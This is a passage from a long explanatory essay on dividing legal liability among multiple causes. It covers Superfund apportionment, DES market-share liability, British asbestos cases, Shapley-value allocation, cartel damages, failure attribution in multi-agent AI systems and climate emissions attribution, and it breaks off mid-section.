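Even under joint and several liability, the victim can bear part of the risk of a defendant's insolvency. In the version with two equally responsible firms, suppose one has only $40. The victim's expected recovery at trial falls from $75 to $60, while the solvent firm's expected payment rises only from $37.50 to $40. The victim bears most of the shortfall because it may win only against the poor firm and collect just $40.

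A reasonable compromise is to keep joint and several liability for blameless victims of indivisible harm and to use reallocation when the victim was also careless. This is a judgement about who should bear a loss that must fall on someone, and it doesn't change each party's share of the blame. If B pays $72 million because A went bankrupt, B pays 60% of the bill but is still only 30% to blame.

### When a court will divide pollution

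The arguments over insolvency matter less if a defendant can show that the harm is divisible. American courts often face this question under the Superfund statute of 1980, which makes polluters pay to clean up hazardous waste. The statute imposes strict liability on a site's current owners and operators, those who owned or operated it when the waste was dumped, those who arranged for the disposal, and those who chose the site and transported waste there. Courts hold each party liable for the whole clean-up unless it can prove a reasonable basis for dividing the harm.

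The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Burlington Northern and Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009). Brown & Bryant stored and sold farm chemicals in Arvin, California, and many of them leaked into the soil and groundwater. Two railway companies owned part of its site. The company was insolvent by 1989, and by 1998 the state and federal governments had spent more than $8 million on the clean-up. They sued the railways and Shell, which had supplied some of the chemicals.

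The trial judge calculated the railways' portion from three figures. Their land made up 19% of the site, Brown & Bryant had leased that land for 45% of the time the company operated at the site, and the relevant chemicals on that land accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. Multiplying these gave about 6%, which the judge raised to 9% to allow for error. An appeal court rejected the calculation as too imprecise and held the railways and Shell liable for everything.

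The Supreme Court restored the 9% share. It accepted that the evidence for the two-thirds figure was weak but thought this harmless, because area and time alone would also have given 9%. The Court released Shell from all liability, reasoning that knowing a customer will spill some of a useful product is not the same as arranging to dispose of it.

*The Burlington Court's Flawed Arithmetic* (Mugdan 2010) criticises the equation. The multiplication is crude, since it treats every acre and every year as equally dirty. One alternative is to compare acre-years, counting 0.9 acres for 13 years on the railway land and 3.8 acres for 28 years on the rest. This gives the railways about 10%, so the choice between the two methods makes little difference here.

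The government objected, more basically, that the judge should have asked what the clean-up would have cost if only the railway land had been polluted. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, wanted to send the case back so that both sides could address the division, because the judge had devised it alone. The outcome also left the governments with most of a bill that Brown & Bryant couldn't pay.

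The Court distinguished this kind of division from contribution. To divide the harm, a defendant must show how much of it came from the defendant's own part of the pollution, and fairness is irrelevant. A court may divide the cost by what seems fair only in contribution, when parties liable for the whole seek repayment from each other.

The firms can use the reservoir shares of $60 million, $36 million and $24 million for contribution among themselves, but those shares don't measure how much harm each firm did. Under the government's test, each firm's share would be zero, because none released enough to hurt anyone alone. But if the cost of filtering the water rises in proportion to the amount of poison, C's 20 units account for a fifth of that separate bill.

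## What if nobody can tell whose product did the harm?

In the reservoir case, we know how much poison each firm released, and poison from every firm was in the water when the town suffered its loss. A different problem arises when only one firm's product harmed a victim and nobody can find out which firm made it. The other firms did not harm her, so they don't count as causes even under the NESS test. American courts faced this problem on a large scale with diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women.

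### A drug with hundreds of makers

British researchers invented DES, which mimics the hormone oestrogen, in 1937 and never patented it. American regulators began approving it to prevent miscarriage in 1947, and by the early 1950s they thought it safe enough for any company to sell without applying for approval. Research in Chicago found in 1953 that DES did not prevent complications in pregnancy, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia entry *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980)*. Doctors kept prescribing it until 1971, when studies linked it to vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it, and regulators banned its use in pregnancy.

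By then few mothers could say whose pills they had taken. All DES was chemically identical, and pharmacists usually filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had. A law review note, *Market Share Liability Adopted to Overcome Defendant Identification Requirement in DES Litigation*, counts about 300 makers and 70 trade names, though Eli Lilly and five or six other companies had 90% of the market.

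Sandra Smith, born in Chicago in 1953, learned in 1978 that she had the cancer. The clinic that had treated her mother dispensed drugs by number and had prescribed "Tab 98", its code for a 25-milligram DES tablet. The doctor and the person who bought the clinic's drugs had both died. Eighty-one companies had sold tablets of that strength at the time.

### From two hunters to two hundred companies

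Lawyers for the daughters relied on *Summers v. Tice*, the case of the two careless hunters. A plaintiff must normally show that a particular defendant more probably than not caused the injury, and the chance for each hunter was only 50%. The California Supreme Court thought it unfair for two proven wrongdoers to escape liability, so it reversed the burden of proof. Each hunter had to show that his shot had not caused the injury, and because neither could, each was liable for the whole loss.

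Judith Sindell, who had had surgery for a malignant bladder tumour, sued eleven DES makers, five of which were still defendants when the case reached the same court. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Justice Stanley Mosk wrote that the *Summers* rule could not apply as it stood. Both hunters in *Summers* had been defendants, so the one who fired the pellet was certain to be among those paying. But about 200 companies had made DES, and the five defendants might not include the one that made the pills Sindell's mother took.

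Sindell also argued that the makers had acted together. Mosk replied that companies commonly rely on one another's tests and copy one another's marketing, and that doing so doesn't amount to a common plan to do wrong. He also declined to apply industry-wide liability, which a federal court had suggested for six makers of blasting caps.

By four votes to three, the court instead created market-share liability, which works as follows:

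1. The plaintiff sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken.
2. Any company can escape by proving that it could not have made the pills. One had already left Sindell's case by showing that it made no DES until after she was born.
3. Each remaining company pays a part of the damages equal to its share of sales.

If the companies in court sold 90% of the drug, there is only a 10% chance that the actual maker is missing. Mosk did not say how large a share was "substantial", though the law review article he drew on had suggested 75% to 80%. In a 1985 suit against a company with 10% of national sales, Mosk's court held that this share was too small.

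### Why a share of sales might be fair

Suppose a company, M, sold 10% of all the pills, every pill was equally dangerous, and the drug caused 1,000 injuries of $1 million each. M's pills caused about 100 of them. M would pay about $100 million in total whether perfect records led it to lose those 100 cases or, with no records, it paid 10% of each claim, or $100,000 to each of the 1,000 women. Mosk quoted a version of this argument in which the company had a fifth of the market, and concluded that each maker would pay for roughly the harm its own product did.

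M would probably not have caused exactly 100 injuries. If each injury independently had a 10% chance of coming from M's pills, the standard deviation of M's total would be the square root of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 9.5. The true number would then have about a 95% chance of lying between 81 and 119, so the harm M did would usually be within a fifth of the amount it was billed for.

M may pay the right total, but nine-tenths of it goes to women it never harmed, and the women it did harm get nine-tenths of their compensation from other companies. Justice Frank Richardson objected in dissent that tort law had for over a century required a match between a defendant's conduct and a plaintiff's injury. His objection is serious if liability is meant to do justice between one wrongdoer and one victim, but much less serious if the purpose is to compensate all the victims and make each company pay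 for the harm its own product caused.

A company's total payments stay in line with the harm it did only if it doesn't have to pay for companies that are missing from the case. Suppose the companies in court sold 70% of the drug. If they had to cover the whole loss, M would pay a seventh of each claim and about $143 million in all. Mosk, writing for a unanimous court in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), ruled this out. Each maker's liability is several only and limited to its market share, so a woman with a $1 million injury would recover only $700,000.

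A company may also pay for more than the harm it caused if its product is easier to trace than others. Suppose 50 of M's victims can identify its pills, while nobody can identify any other company's. M pays those 50 women $50 million, then 10% of the other 950 claims, another $95 million. In total, it pays $145 million, though its pills caused $100 million of harm.

### New York and the pill that was not the one

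By 1989 New York's courts had nearly 500 DES cases. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), Chief Judge Sol Wachtler based each company's liability on its share of the national market. California had found smaller markets too hard to measure, and many of the New York plaintiffs' mothers had probably taken the drug in other states. Wachtler accepted that national shares would not match the harm each company had done in New York. He therefore replaced Mosk's justification with another, that each company should pay in proportion to the risk it had created for the public as a whole.

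On this view, a company can't avoid liability by proving that a plaintiff's mother took someone else's pills. Only a company that had not sold DES for use in pregnancy can avoid it. Upjohn had sold DES for pregnancy as a soft capsule, but three of the mothers remembered round tablets or pills. Rexall had sold its DES only through its own shops, and two of the families had used other pharmacies. Both companies still stayed in the case. Wachtler thought it would be a windfall for a company to avoid paying because its pill was easy to recognise.

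Judge Milton Mollen accepted the national market but would have released Upjohn and Rexall, on the ordinary principle that nobody should recover from a company that could not have injured her. He would also have made the remaining companies jointly and severally liable so that victims were paid in full. Wachtler answered that a tiny company might then owe every claim in full merely because its pills looked like other companies' pills.

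Wachtler's own rule can also make a company's liability depend on what its pills looked like. New York still applies ordinary product liability when a victim can identify the maker. If M's capsules were so distinctive that all 100 of its victims recognised them, M would pay those women $100 million. It would also owe 10% of the other 900 claims, a further $90 million, even though everybody knew it had not caused those injuries. In California, M would pay only the $100 million, because it could prove that it had not made the pills in the other 900 cases.

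Wisconsin and Washington had adopted other versions in 1984. Wisconsin let a jury assess how much risk each company had created for the particular plaintiff, and the jury could consider whether the company had tested the drug or warned about it. This is closer to judging fault than relying on sales figures is, but Wachtler feared that juries would have to repeat the assessment for scores of companies in hundreds of cases.

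Washington presumed that the companies remaining in a case had equal shares. If there were four, each owed 25% unless it proved that its true share was smaller. If two of them proved shares of 10% and 5%, the other two would divide the remaining 85%.

| State | How the court sets a company's share | Can a company escape by proving it did not make the pills? | Who bears the missing companies' shares? |
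|---|---|---|---|
| California | Share of sales | Yes | The victim |
| Wisconsin | Risk to this victim, as a jury assesses it | Yes | The companies in court |
| Washington | Equal shares, unless a company proves a smaller one | Yes | Usually companies that cannot prove their share; otherwise the victim |
| New York | Share of national sales | No | The victim |

### The courts that refused

Sandra Smith's suit against Eli Lilly and other drug makers reached the Illinois Supreme Court in 1990. A lower court had adopted Washington's version of market-share liability, but the Supreme Court rejected the doctrine altogether.

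Some of its reasons were practical, and these are weaker than they look. A trial judge in Los Angeles had spent more than four weeks on the sales figures and concluded that the necessary data did not exist. Smith had also failed to name 63 of the 81 possible makers, so the company responsible might well be absent. But lawyers in San Francisco did eventually compile national figures. The number of missing companies is also a poor guide to their share of sales when a handful of firms dominate, and one of those firms, Eli Lilly, was still in Smith's case.

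The court also argued that market-share liability made each company an insurer of its competitors' products. That criticism is fair to make of Washington's version, under which a small company that had lost its records might pay for firms that had gone out of business. It is much weaker against California's version after *Brown*, because M never owes more than its own share.

Every version is also open to the objection that a woman can be better off not knowing which company made her mother's pills. If she knows and that company is bankrupt, she recovers nothing, but if she doesn't know, she can collect from several solvent companies. It is hard to see why ignorance should help her, though a court could reduce the difference by letting her recover by market share in either case.

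The Illinois court also doubted the rule would make drugs safer, since judgment would come almost 40 years after the sales. It feared companies might develop fewer useful drugs, and thought so large a change should be left to the legislature. The top courts of Missouri and Iowa had already rejected the rule on similar grounds. All three refusals rested on the principle that creating a risk is not enough for liability without proof that the risk led to the plaintiff's injury.

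### What kind of product the rule fits

The argument from M's $100 million requires four conditions:

- The products are interchangeable, so that the victim has no way of telling them apart.
- Each unit sold carries the same risk.
- The court can define the market, including the place, the period and the use of the product.
- Companies responsible for most of the sales are in court.

The condition of equal risk matters for safety as well as fairness. Suppose M found a way to make its pills harmless and kept its 10% of sales. It would prevent 100 injuries, or $100 million in harm, but it would still owe 10% of the remaining 900 claims, so its bill would fall only from $100 million to $90 million. This was less of a problem with DES because every company used the same formula. M could reduce the danger mainly by selling less for use in pregnancy, which would also reduce its market share.

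Few other products have met the conditions. In 1987 the Ohio Supreme Court refused to apply the rule to asbestos, because different products contained different amounts of it and the largest supplier could not be sued. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but rival AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards.

In 1989 the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to divide liability among vaccine makers by market share. The case concerned a child who became severely disabled after a vaccination against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, and whose family could not identify the manufacturer. One of the court's reasons was that liability had already driven companies out of the business and might threaten the supply. Congress had also set up a separate compensation scheme for people injured by vaccines. Two years earlier, a federal court in California had allowed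 a similar claim, in which the plaintiffs alleged manufacturing defects across the industry.

In lead paint cases, the outcome has depended largely on whether the court accepted the makers' pigments as interchangeable. In *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to divide liability for a Philadelphia child's poisoning among makers of lead pigment. The pigments differed chemically, and the body absorbed some more readily than others. The paint could also have gone onto the walls at any time in about a century, during which companies entered and left the market. Wisconsin's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005) and extended its DES rule to white lead pigment. The state legislature sharply restricted that rule in 2011.

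### When there is only one disaster

Now suppose that M's industry causes a single catastrophe instead of 1,000 separate injuries. One unit of the product, from an unknown maker, does $1 billion of damage. M has 10% of the market, so it pays $100 million. But M caused either all of the damage or none of it, so there is a 90% chance that it pays $100 million too much and a 10% chance that it pays $900 million too little. No later case will correct the error. Even with ten such disasters, there would be a 35% chance that M had caused none of them.

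Mosk's justification therefore fails for a single catastrophe. The payment is still reasonable as a measure of risk, since a 10% chance of having caused $1 billion of damage amounts to $100 million in expected damage. A company that can pay its debts faces the same expected cost as it would if courts could always identify the company responsible.

If a company can't pay for all the harm, market-share liability may deter it better than a rule that charges only the culprit. Suppose M has 10% of the market and only $200 million, and a catastrophe does $1 billion in harm. If courts can identify the culprit, M has a 10% chance of losing its $200 million, an expected cost of $20 million. Under market-share liability, M pays $100 million every time.

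These are good reasons for the charge, but they make it a charge for creating risk. Someone who defends it has to say, with Wachtler, that exposing the public to danger is enough to make a company owe money. But then it is odd that M pays nothing if it creates the same danger and nobody is hurt. One answer is that nobody needs compensation until somebody is hurt, and those who created the danger are then the fairest people to ask. That answer works fairly well as a reason to raise money from them when nobody can tell whose product did the harm. It gives no reason to blame M for the catastrophe, and sales would be a poor measure of blame anyway, because a careful company and a reckless one can have the same market share.

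### Shares of risk in British asbestos cases

British judges reached a similar idea in cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos. Many victims had breathed in asbestos while working for several careless employers. More exposure increases the risk, but doctors could not tell which employer's fibres had started the cancer, so every claim failed the but-for test. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that an employer could be liable if it had materially increased the worker's risk.

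In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords returned to how much each employer owed. Vernon Barker had worked with asbestos for two employers, one of which had since become insolvent, and later while self-employed. The majority reasoned that an employer liable for creating a risk should pay only for its share of that risk, which courts could estimate from how long and how intensely it had exposed the worker. If four employers had exposed a worker equally and two had disappeared without insurance, his family would recover half its loss.

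Within three months, Parliament reversed this result for mesothelioma through section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, which makes the responsible employers jointly and severally liable. The family in the example could therefore recover full damages from either of the two remaining employers. The Act did not change the reasoning in *Barker* for other diseases, and in 2016 the Court of Appeal applied it in the case of a man who had died of lung cancer. The six employers his family sued accounted for about 35% of his exposure to asbestos, and each had to pay only for its own share of the exposure.

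The British employers in *Barker* had endangered the worker who later fell ill, whereas Upjohn's capsules created no risk for a woman whose mother took another company's tablets. Dividing liability by share of risk is therefore easier to defend in *Barker* as something a company owes to a particular victim, while the New York rule makes more sense as a way to make an industry pay for the injuries its product caused.

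## Can a formula divide one loss fairly?

The reservoir shares of $60 million for A, $36 million for B and $24 million for C follow the quantity of poison, much as the British asbestos shares follow exposure. But they don't reflect that B and C, even together, could not have harmed the town without A, whereas A needed only one of them.

The Shapley value takes this into account. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group produces together, and economists use it to divide the costs or profits of joint ventures. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies it to harms with more causes than were needed to produce them.

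### Six orders

The calculation starts with a function, v, that gives the harm each possible group of firms would have done if the others had released nothing. At the reservoir, v is $120 million for A and B together, for A and C together, and for all three firms, and zero for every other group. Only the release by all three happened, so the other figures are hypothetical.

The next step is to imagine the firms releasing their poison one at a time and charge the whole loss to the firm whose release brings the poison in the reservoir to 60 units. The real order doesn't matter, so the calculation covers every possible order.

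| Order | Units in the reservoir after each release | Firm that brings about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 80, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 70, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 30, 80, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 30, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 20, 70, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 20, 50, 100 | A |

A brings about the harm in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each. A therefore owes four-sixths of the loss, or $80 million, and B and C owe $20 million each. In the variant, where the firms release 40, 30 and 30 units, the second firm to join always completes the dose. Each firm comes second in two orders, so each owes $40 million.

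The general formula gives the same answer without listing the orders. If there are n parties, and s of them belong to a group S, party i's share is the sum, over every group S that includes i, of

(s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n! × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The exclamation marks mean factorials, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The bracket measures how much harm i adds to the group, and the factorials give the fraction of orders in which i joins exactly those partners. For A, the pairs AB and AC each have a weight of one-sixth and contribute $20 million, and the group of all three has a weight of one-third and contributes $40 million.

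If we count each release as a whole, a firm in the reservoir case owes something under this formula exactly when it passes the NESS test. Unlike the test, the formula also sets how much the firm owes.

### Four conditions

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole loss.
- Parties that would add the same harm to every group pay the same.
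- A party that would never add any harm pays nothing.
- If there are two separate losses, a party's share of both together equals the sum of its shares of each.

A court could meet the first three conditions by splitting every loss equally among its causes. The fourth rules this out, because if A, B and C caused one loss and only A and B caused another, an equal split of the combined bill would charge C for harm it didn't cause. Ferey and Dehez argue that the fourth condition fits the American Law Institute's Restatement, under which courts should treat separable harms separately.

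Under the four conditions, B and C owe the same, although B released 50% more poison, because B's extra 10 units never decide whether a group reaches the threshold. This result is strange to anyone who thinks every unit of poison should count equally, and none of the conditions shows that view to be wrong.

The disagreement shrinks if nobody knows precisely where the threshold is. If it were above 70 units and no higher than 80, A and B would owe $60 million each and C nothing. If it were above 80, all three would be necessary and each would owe $40 million. If every threshold between 60 and 90 is equally likely, the average shares are $60 million for A, $40 million for B and $20 million for C. If every threshold from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the average shares exactly equal the shares by quantity. Dividing by quantity is therefore a sensible approximation when toxicologists know very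 little about the threshold, but it is harder to defend when they know it precisely.

### Awards that no group can object to

*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) proposes another test of fairness, under which nobody can object to an award if every group pays at least the harm it would have done alone (its "potential damage") and no more than the harm its participation added. The paper builds on a more mathematical one that Ferey and Dehez published in 2013.

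The test works well when one injury follows another. Their main example is *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an English Court of Appeal case. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on the bank's poorly maintained forecourt. Hospital doctors then carelessly advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank paid her £165,953 for all her losses and claimed contribution from the hospital trust.

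The court put the damage from the fall at £53,945 and the damage from the amputation at £112,008. The hospital trust had no part in the fall, so the bank bore all of the first sum. Both had contributed to the amputation, and the court held the bank 25% responsible and the trust 75%. In total, the bank therefore bore about £82,000 and the trust about £84,000.

The ordinary Shapley value would split the cost of the amputation equally, leaving the bank with about £110,000. Ferey and Dehez get the court's result from a weighted version, in which a judge gives more weight to the party that behaved worse. They find the same logic in the Restatement's two-step method, under which a jury first divides the damage by cause and then apportions liability for each indivisible part by degree of responsibility.

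For injuries that follow one another, every unobjectionable award corresponds to some set of weights, so the court's award in *Webb* would have fitted the weighted formula whatever percentages it had chosen for the amputation. The formula is a good way to check that nobody pays for harm that happened before they were involved, but a judge can't use it to determine whether 75% was the right figure for the doctors.

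Other formulas produce unobjectionable awards in these cases. One is the nucleolus, which minimizes the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied group. But unlike the Shapley value, the nucleolus can make the last party's bill depend on how much damage an earlier party did before the last one acted. *Axiomatic analysis of liability problems with rooted-tree networks in tort law* (Oishi, van der Laan and van den Brink, 2022) sets out conditions for choosing between the two rules when the chain of injuries has several branches.

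The test's result is much less welcome at the reservoir, where A must pay the full $120 million. B and C can owe nothing, because removing either one alone would not have reduced the loss. In the variant, no award passes the test, because no firm may pay anything and yet somebody must. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge that the same is true of the two merging fires, and fall back on an equal split. In their other article, they consider a salmon pond with the same structure as the reservoir and say that making the one necessary polluter pay everything could hardly be fair. That view is reasonable, but it means giving up their own test in the cases where causation is most disputed.

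### Degrees of responsibility that need not add up

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure in 2004. If k other things would have to change before a party's act became decisive, that party's degree of responsibility is 1 ÷ (1 + k).

A's release was already decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1. B's release would become decisive if C had released nothing, so B's degree is 1/2, and C's is 1/2 for the same reason. In the variant, each firm's degree is 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. If she wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1/6.

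The reservoir figures add up to 2 in the main case and 1.5 in the variant. A court that multiplied them by the loss would collect $240 million or $180 million, so it would have to rescale them before using them to divide damages. A total above 1 is much less of a problem for blame, since two people can both be fully to blame for a crime they commit together. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), experiments suggest that the measure predicts fairly well how people judge members of a group.

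Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected given what it knew. If C was sure about A's release but thought there was an even chance that B would release nothing, its degree of blame is 3/4, the average of 1 and 1/2. The Shapley value does not account for what C knew unless a judge includes it in the weights.

### Cartels and "relative responsibility"

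European law already requires something like the Shapley value, though it doesn't name it. When competitors illegally agree to keep prices high, a customer can recover its whole loss from any of them. Under a 2014 European Union directive, the competitors must then divide the bill according to "their relative responsibility for the harm caused". The directive does not specify how to measure that responsibility.

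Napel and Welter (2021), in *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, propose using the Shapley value to divide the damages. For each group of firms, they estimate how much more a customer would have paid if only those firms had colluded and the rest had competed. A firm can't collude alone, so a single firm adds nothing to the price. The members of a two-firm cartel therefore always owe half each, even if one made 90% of the sales, because either could have restored competition by refusing to join.

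With more firms, the shares can depend on which customer is suing. Napel and Welter describe identical cement plants around a lake that ships can't cross. A builder on the southern shore would have paid much less if a nearby plant had stayed out of the cartel, but a plant on the northern shore made less difference to the builder's price. The nearby plant therefore owes the builder more, although every plant has the same market share. In Napel and Welter's simplest model, the firm that made the sale is responsible for between an equal share and half of the loss. In a cartel of ten equal firms, that firm's market share would be 10%, but its Shapley share could approach 50%.

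Some of these differences cancel out if every customer sues. Napel and Welter therefore simulated four-firm cartels and compared each firm's total bill under the Shapley value with its bill under several simpler rules. None of the simpler rules reliably came close to the Shapley result. Dividing by profit was the least accurate rule when the firms differed in market size, but the most accurate when they differed in how closely their products competed. Whether sales or revenue shares were more accurate also depended on how the firms differed.

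This is good evidence that market shares are a poor substitute for Shapley shares, at least in the kinds of market Napel and Welter modelled. It doesn't show that a court can calculate the Shapley shares. They quote a practitioner who thinks the necessary data would be extremely hard or impossible to obtain in almost all real cases. They reply that a rough version works surprisingly well. For that version, an economist only has to judge whether each hypothetical cartel could have raised prices significantly.

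### What it does to incentives

In *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, Lando and Schweizer (2021) consider whether these ways of assigning causation lead people to take care. In their example, two firms can each spend $49 to avoid polluting a river. If both pollute, they kill $100 worth of fish, and if only one does, it kills $70 worth. It is best for both to prevent the pollution, because they would spend $98 in total to save $100 worth of fish.

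If both firms pollute and each pays only for the harm that would not have happened without it, each owes $30. Neither wants to spend $49 to save $30, so both go on polluting. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that careful behaviour by everyone is always stable under this but-for test, and it is stable here too, since a firm that polluted alone would owe $70. But Lando and Schweizer show that carelessness by everyone can also be stable when the harms added by each party sum to less than the total.

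Dividing the loss by the Shapley value removes the bad outcome. If both firms pollute, each owes $50, the average of the $70 in harm it would have caused alone and the $30 it added to the other's harm. If only one pollutes, it owes the full $70. Both amounts are more than the $49 that prevention costs, so each firm does better to prevent the pollution whatever the other does.

The NESS test also works if the firms it identifies must together pay the whole loss. Lando and Schweizer prove a more general result for parties that act at the same time under a correct standard of care. If the careless parties always pay at least the full harm their carelessness caused, no wasteful outcome is stable. An equal split and a division by quantity both meet that requirement. Incentives are therefore a good reason to move beyond the but-for test, but a weak reason to prefer the Shapley value to other ways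 of sharing the whole loss.

### Who counts as a party, and compared with what?

Three firms form eight groups, including the empty one. With n parties there are 2ⁿ groups, or 1,024 for ten parties and more than a billion for thirty, and all but one or two are hypothetical. Even so, one threshold and a list of releases are enough to work out the outcome for every group in the reservoir case, and when injuries follow one another, a court needs only the extra damage done at each stage. The method does need a reliable model of how contributions combine, which may not exist for a new kind of disaster.

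Reorganising a company can change the result even if the model is perfect. If A's business had belonged to two independent firms that released 25 units each, any three of the four firms, but no two, would have released enough to poison the town. Each would owe $30 million. Together, the two halves of A would pay $60 million instead of $80 million, and B and C would each pay $10 million more. If B and C had instead been a single firm, it would have released 50 units, as A did, and each firm would owe $60 million. Shares based on quantity released stay the same however the firms are organised. A court could treat companies under common ownership as one, but the problem would remain in an industry that happens to contain many small independent firms.

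The choice of parties matters just as much. Ferey and Dehez point out that adding someone irrelevant, such as a careless driver on a distant motorway, does not distort the calculation, because he never adds to the harm and so pays nothing. But adding someone whose help was necessary can change the shares. If A could not have operated without its electricity supplier, and the supplier counts as a party, A and the supplier owe $50 million each and B and C owe $10 million each. The formula does not distinguish the company that sold the electricity from the one that spilled the poison, so a court has to decide who did wrong before using it.

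Victims can count as parties too. If the town's waterworks could have prevented the loss but carelessly ignored an alarm, the arithmetic is the same as for the electricity supplier, and the town bears $50 million of its own loss. That share may be far too large for one employee's brief lapse, so a judge would again need weights.

The parties may also disagree about what each of them should have done instead. As with the steam train, the comparison can be with careful operation or with no operation. Lando and Schweizer note that American courts normally compare with careful operation, but may compare with no operation when they lack evidence about what care would have achieved.

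The reservoir calculation so far has assumed that a firm acting lawfully would have released nothing. If each firm instead had a permit for five units, A's excess alone would take the total to 60, enough to cause the loss, because the others would lawfully add five units each. B and C's excesses together would take it only to 55, which is not enough, so A would owe the full $120 million. With permits for 10 units each, B and C's excesses together would also be enough, and the shares would return to $80 million for A and $20 million each for B and C, although the firms released the same amounts in all three cases.

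The formula also has trouble with pre-emption, because it depends only on the final harm each group would have done, not on how the harm came about. In the case of the poison and the axe, only the axe killed the woman. But either attacker alone would have killed her, so the formula assigns each of them half the responsibility, just as it does with the two merging fires.

Lando and Schweizer, who prefer the Shapley value to the NESS test, give an example that raises the same worry. A doctor prescribes a drug that would kill a patient, and a nurse carelessly fails to give it. The patient survives but gets sicker for lack of treatment. If a death counts as a loss of 10 and the illness as a loss of 1, the Shapley value is 5 for the doctor and minus 4 for the nurse, because her mistake saved a life. After the court limits payments to the actual loss, the doctor pays for the illness and the nurse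 pays nothing. The NESS test gives the opposite result, since the patient would have gone untreated whatever the doctor prescribed. It is odd to say that the doctor caused the illness, even though his mistake was worse and that may be a good reason to punish him.

### Systems of AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply the Shapley value to failures in AI systems where several agents, programs built on large language models, divide up a task. These systems have an advantage over a reservoir because researchers can run them again. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the common approach, which is to change part of a system, rerun it and measure how the result differs.

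*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies this to the steps in an agent's failed attempt at a task. The method keeps some steps as they happened, has the model choose the others again, and repeats this many times. The value of v for the fixed steps is how often the failure recurs. The method then estimates the shares from a random sample of orders, since trying all orders would take too long. When two steps are jointly responsible for a failure, each gets half.

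Changing one step at a time can mislead, because the model also regenerates every later step. An early step that had nothing to do with the failure may then seem important only because the rerun happened to avoid the real mistake.

Some researchers in this field assign responsibility to one component instead of dividing it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a set of test cases for methods of diagnosing failures, attributes each failure to the component where it first became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, the checker is responsible under this rule. The Shapley value would give each agent half the responsibility if either could have prevented the failure by working properly. An engineer who wants to know what to repair first may prefer the single answer, but it would be a poor way to divide a bill between the two companies that supplied the agents.

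Other researchers use a language model to identify what went wrong from the record of a failure. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that this has low accuracy, often because the model confuses symptoms with causes. The paper instead uses Shapley values alongside other causal methods. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using Shapley shares to train the agents, so that each learns from its own part in the result.

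All this work aims to repair or improve software, not to settle who should pay. It could still help a court after an accident involving several companies' agents, if the companies had kept the same versions of the models and a full record of what happened. Rerunning the agents would show how often they fail in different combinations, but not what their users or a rival developer would have done if one company had stayed out of the market.

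## How have shares of climate damage been worked out?

Climate scientists can run a simplified model of the climate with and without the oil company Chevron's emissions. The difference between the two runs is a leave-one-out estimate, which is the actual harm minus what it would have been with one party removed. It turns the but-for test into a measurement of how much harm a party added. In the reservoir example, this method attributes all the harm to A and none to B or C, but it works much better for carbon.

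### Whose carbon is it?

The calculation starts with a record of who emitted what. Most studies of companies use Carbon Majors, a public database that grew out of work Richard Heede published in 2014. It estimates emissions by multiplying the amount of coal, oil, gas and cement each producer reported by standard figures for emissions per unit. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that covers 180 producers from 1854 to 2023. These producers account for 75% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement, or 57% when the total includes emissions from land use. Some are states. The former Soviet Union is the largest, and China's coal industry counts as a single producer.

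The most disputed feature of the database is that it attributes emissions from burning fuel to the companies that sell it. When a driver burns Chevron petrol, the database counts the exhaust as Chevron's. Accountants call these "scope 3" emissions, while "scope 1" covers what the company itself emits as it drills and refines. One could equally assign the exhaust to the driver or to the country where she lives. Quilcaille and colleagues describe their choice as a modelling decision that leaves the wider question of responsibility open.

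Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, defend holding fossil fuel producers liable. They write that the companies have accurately predicted global warming since the 1970s, and then used their money and influence to cast doubt on it. They compare the companies to a drug maker, which is liable for failing to warn patients about side effects even if the drug does a lot of good.

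That is a good argument for holding the companies liable for something, but a weaker one for charging them for every tonne, because drivers and power station operators chose to burn the fuel and benefited from it, and many continued after the danger was widely known. If emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide required both a seller and a burner, the Shapley value would assign half the charge to each. If one court charges Chevron for the exhaust and another charges the driver's country, they will also collect twice for the same tonne.

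### Removing one company

Callahan and Mankin estimate how much income the world lost between 1991 and 2020 because of extreme heat from each company's emissions. They leave out producers that the database lists as nation states, which leaves 111 companies. For each one, they go through four steps:

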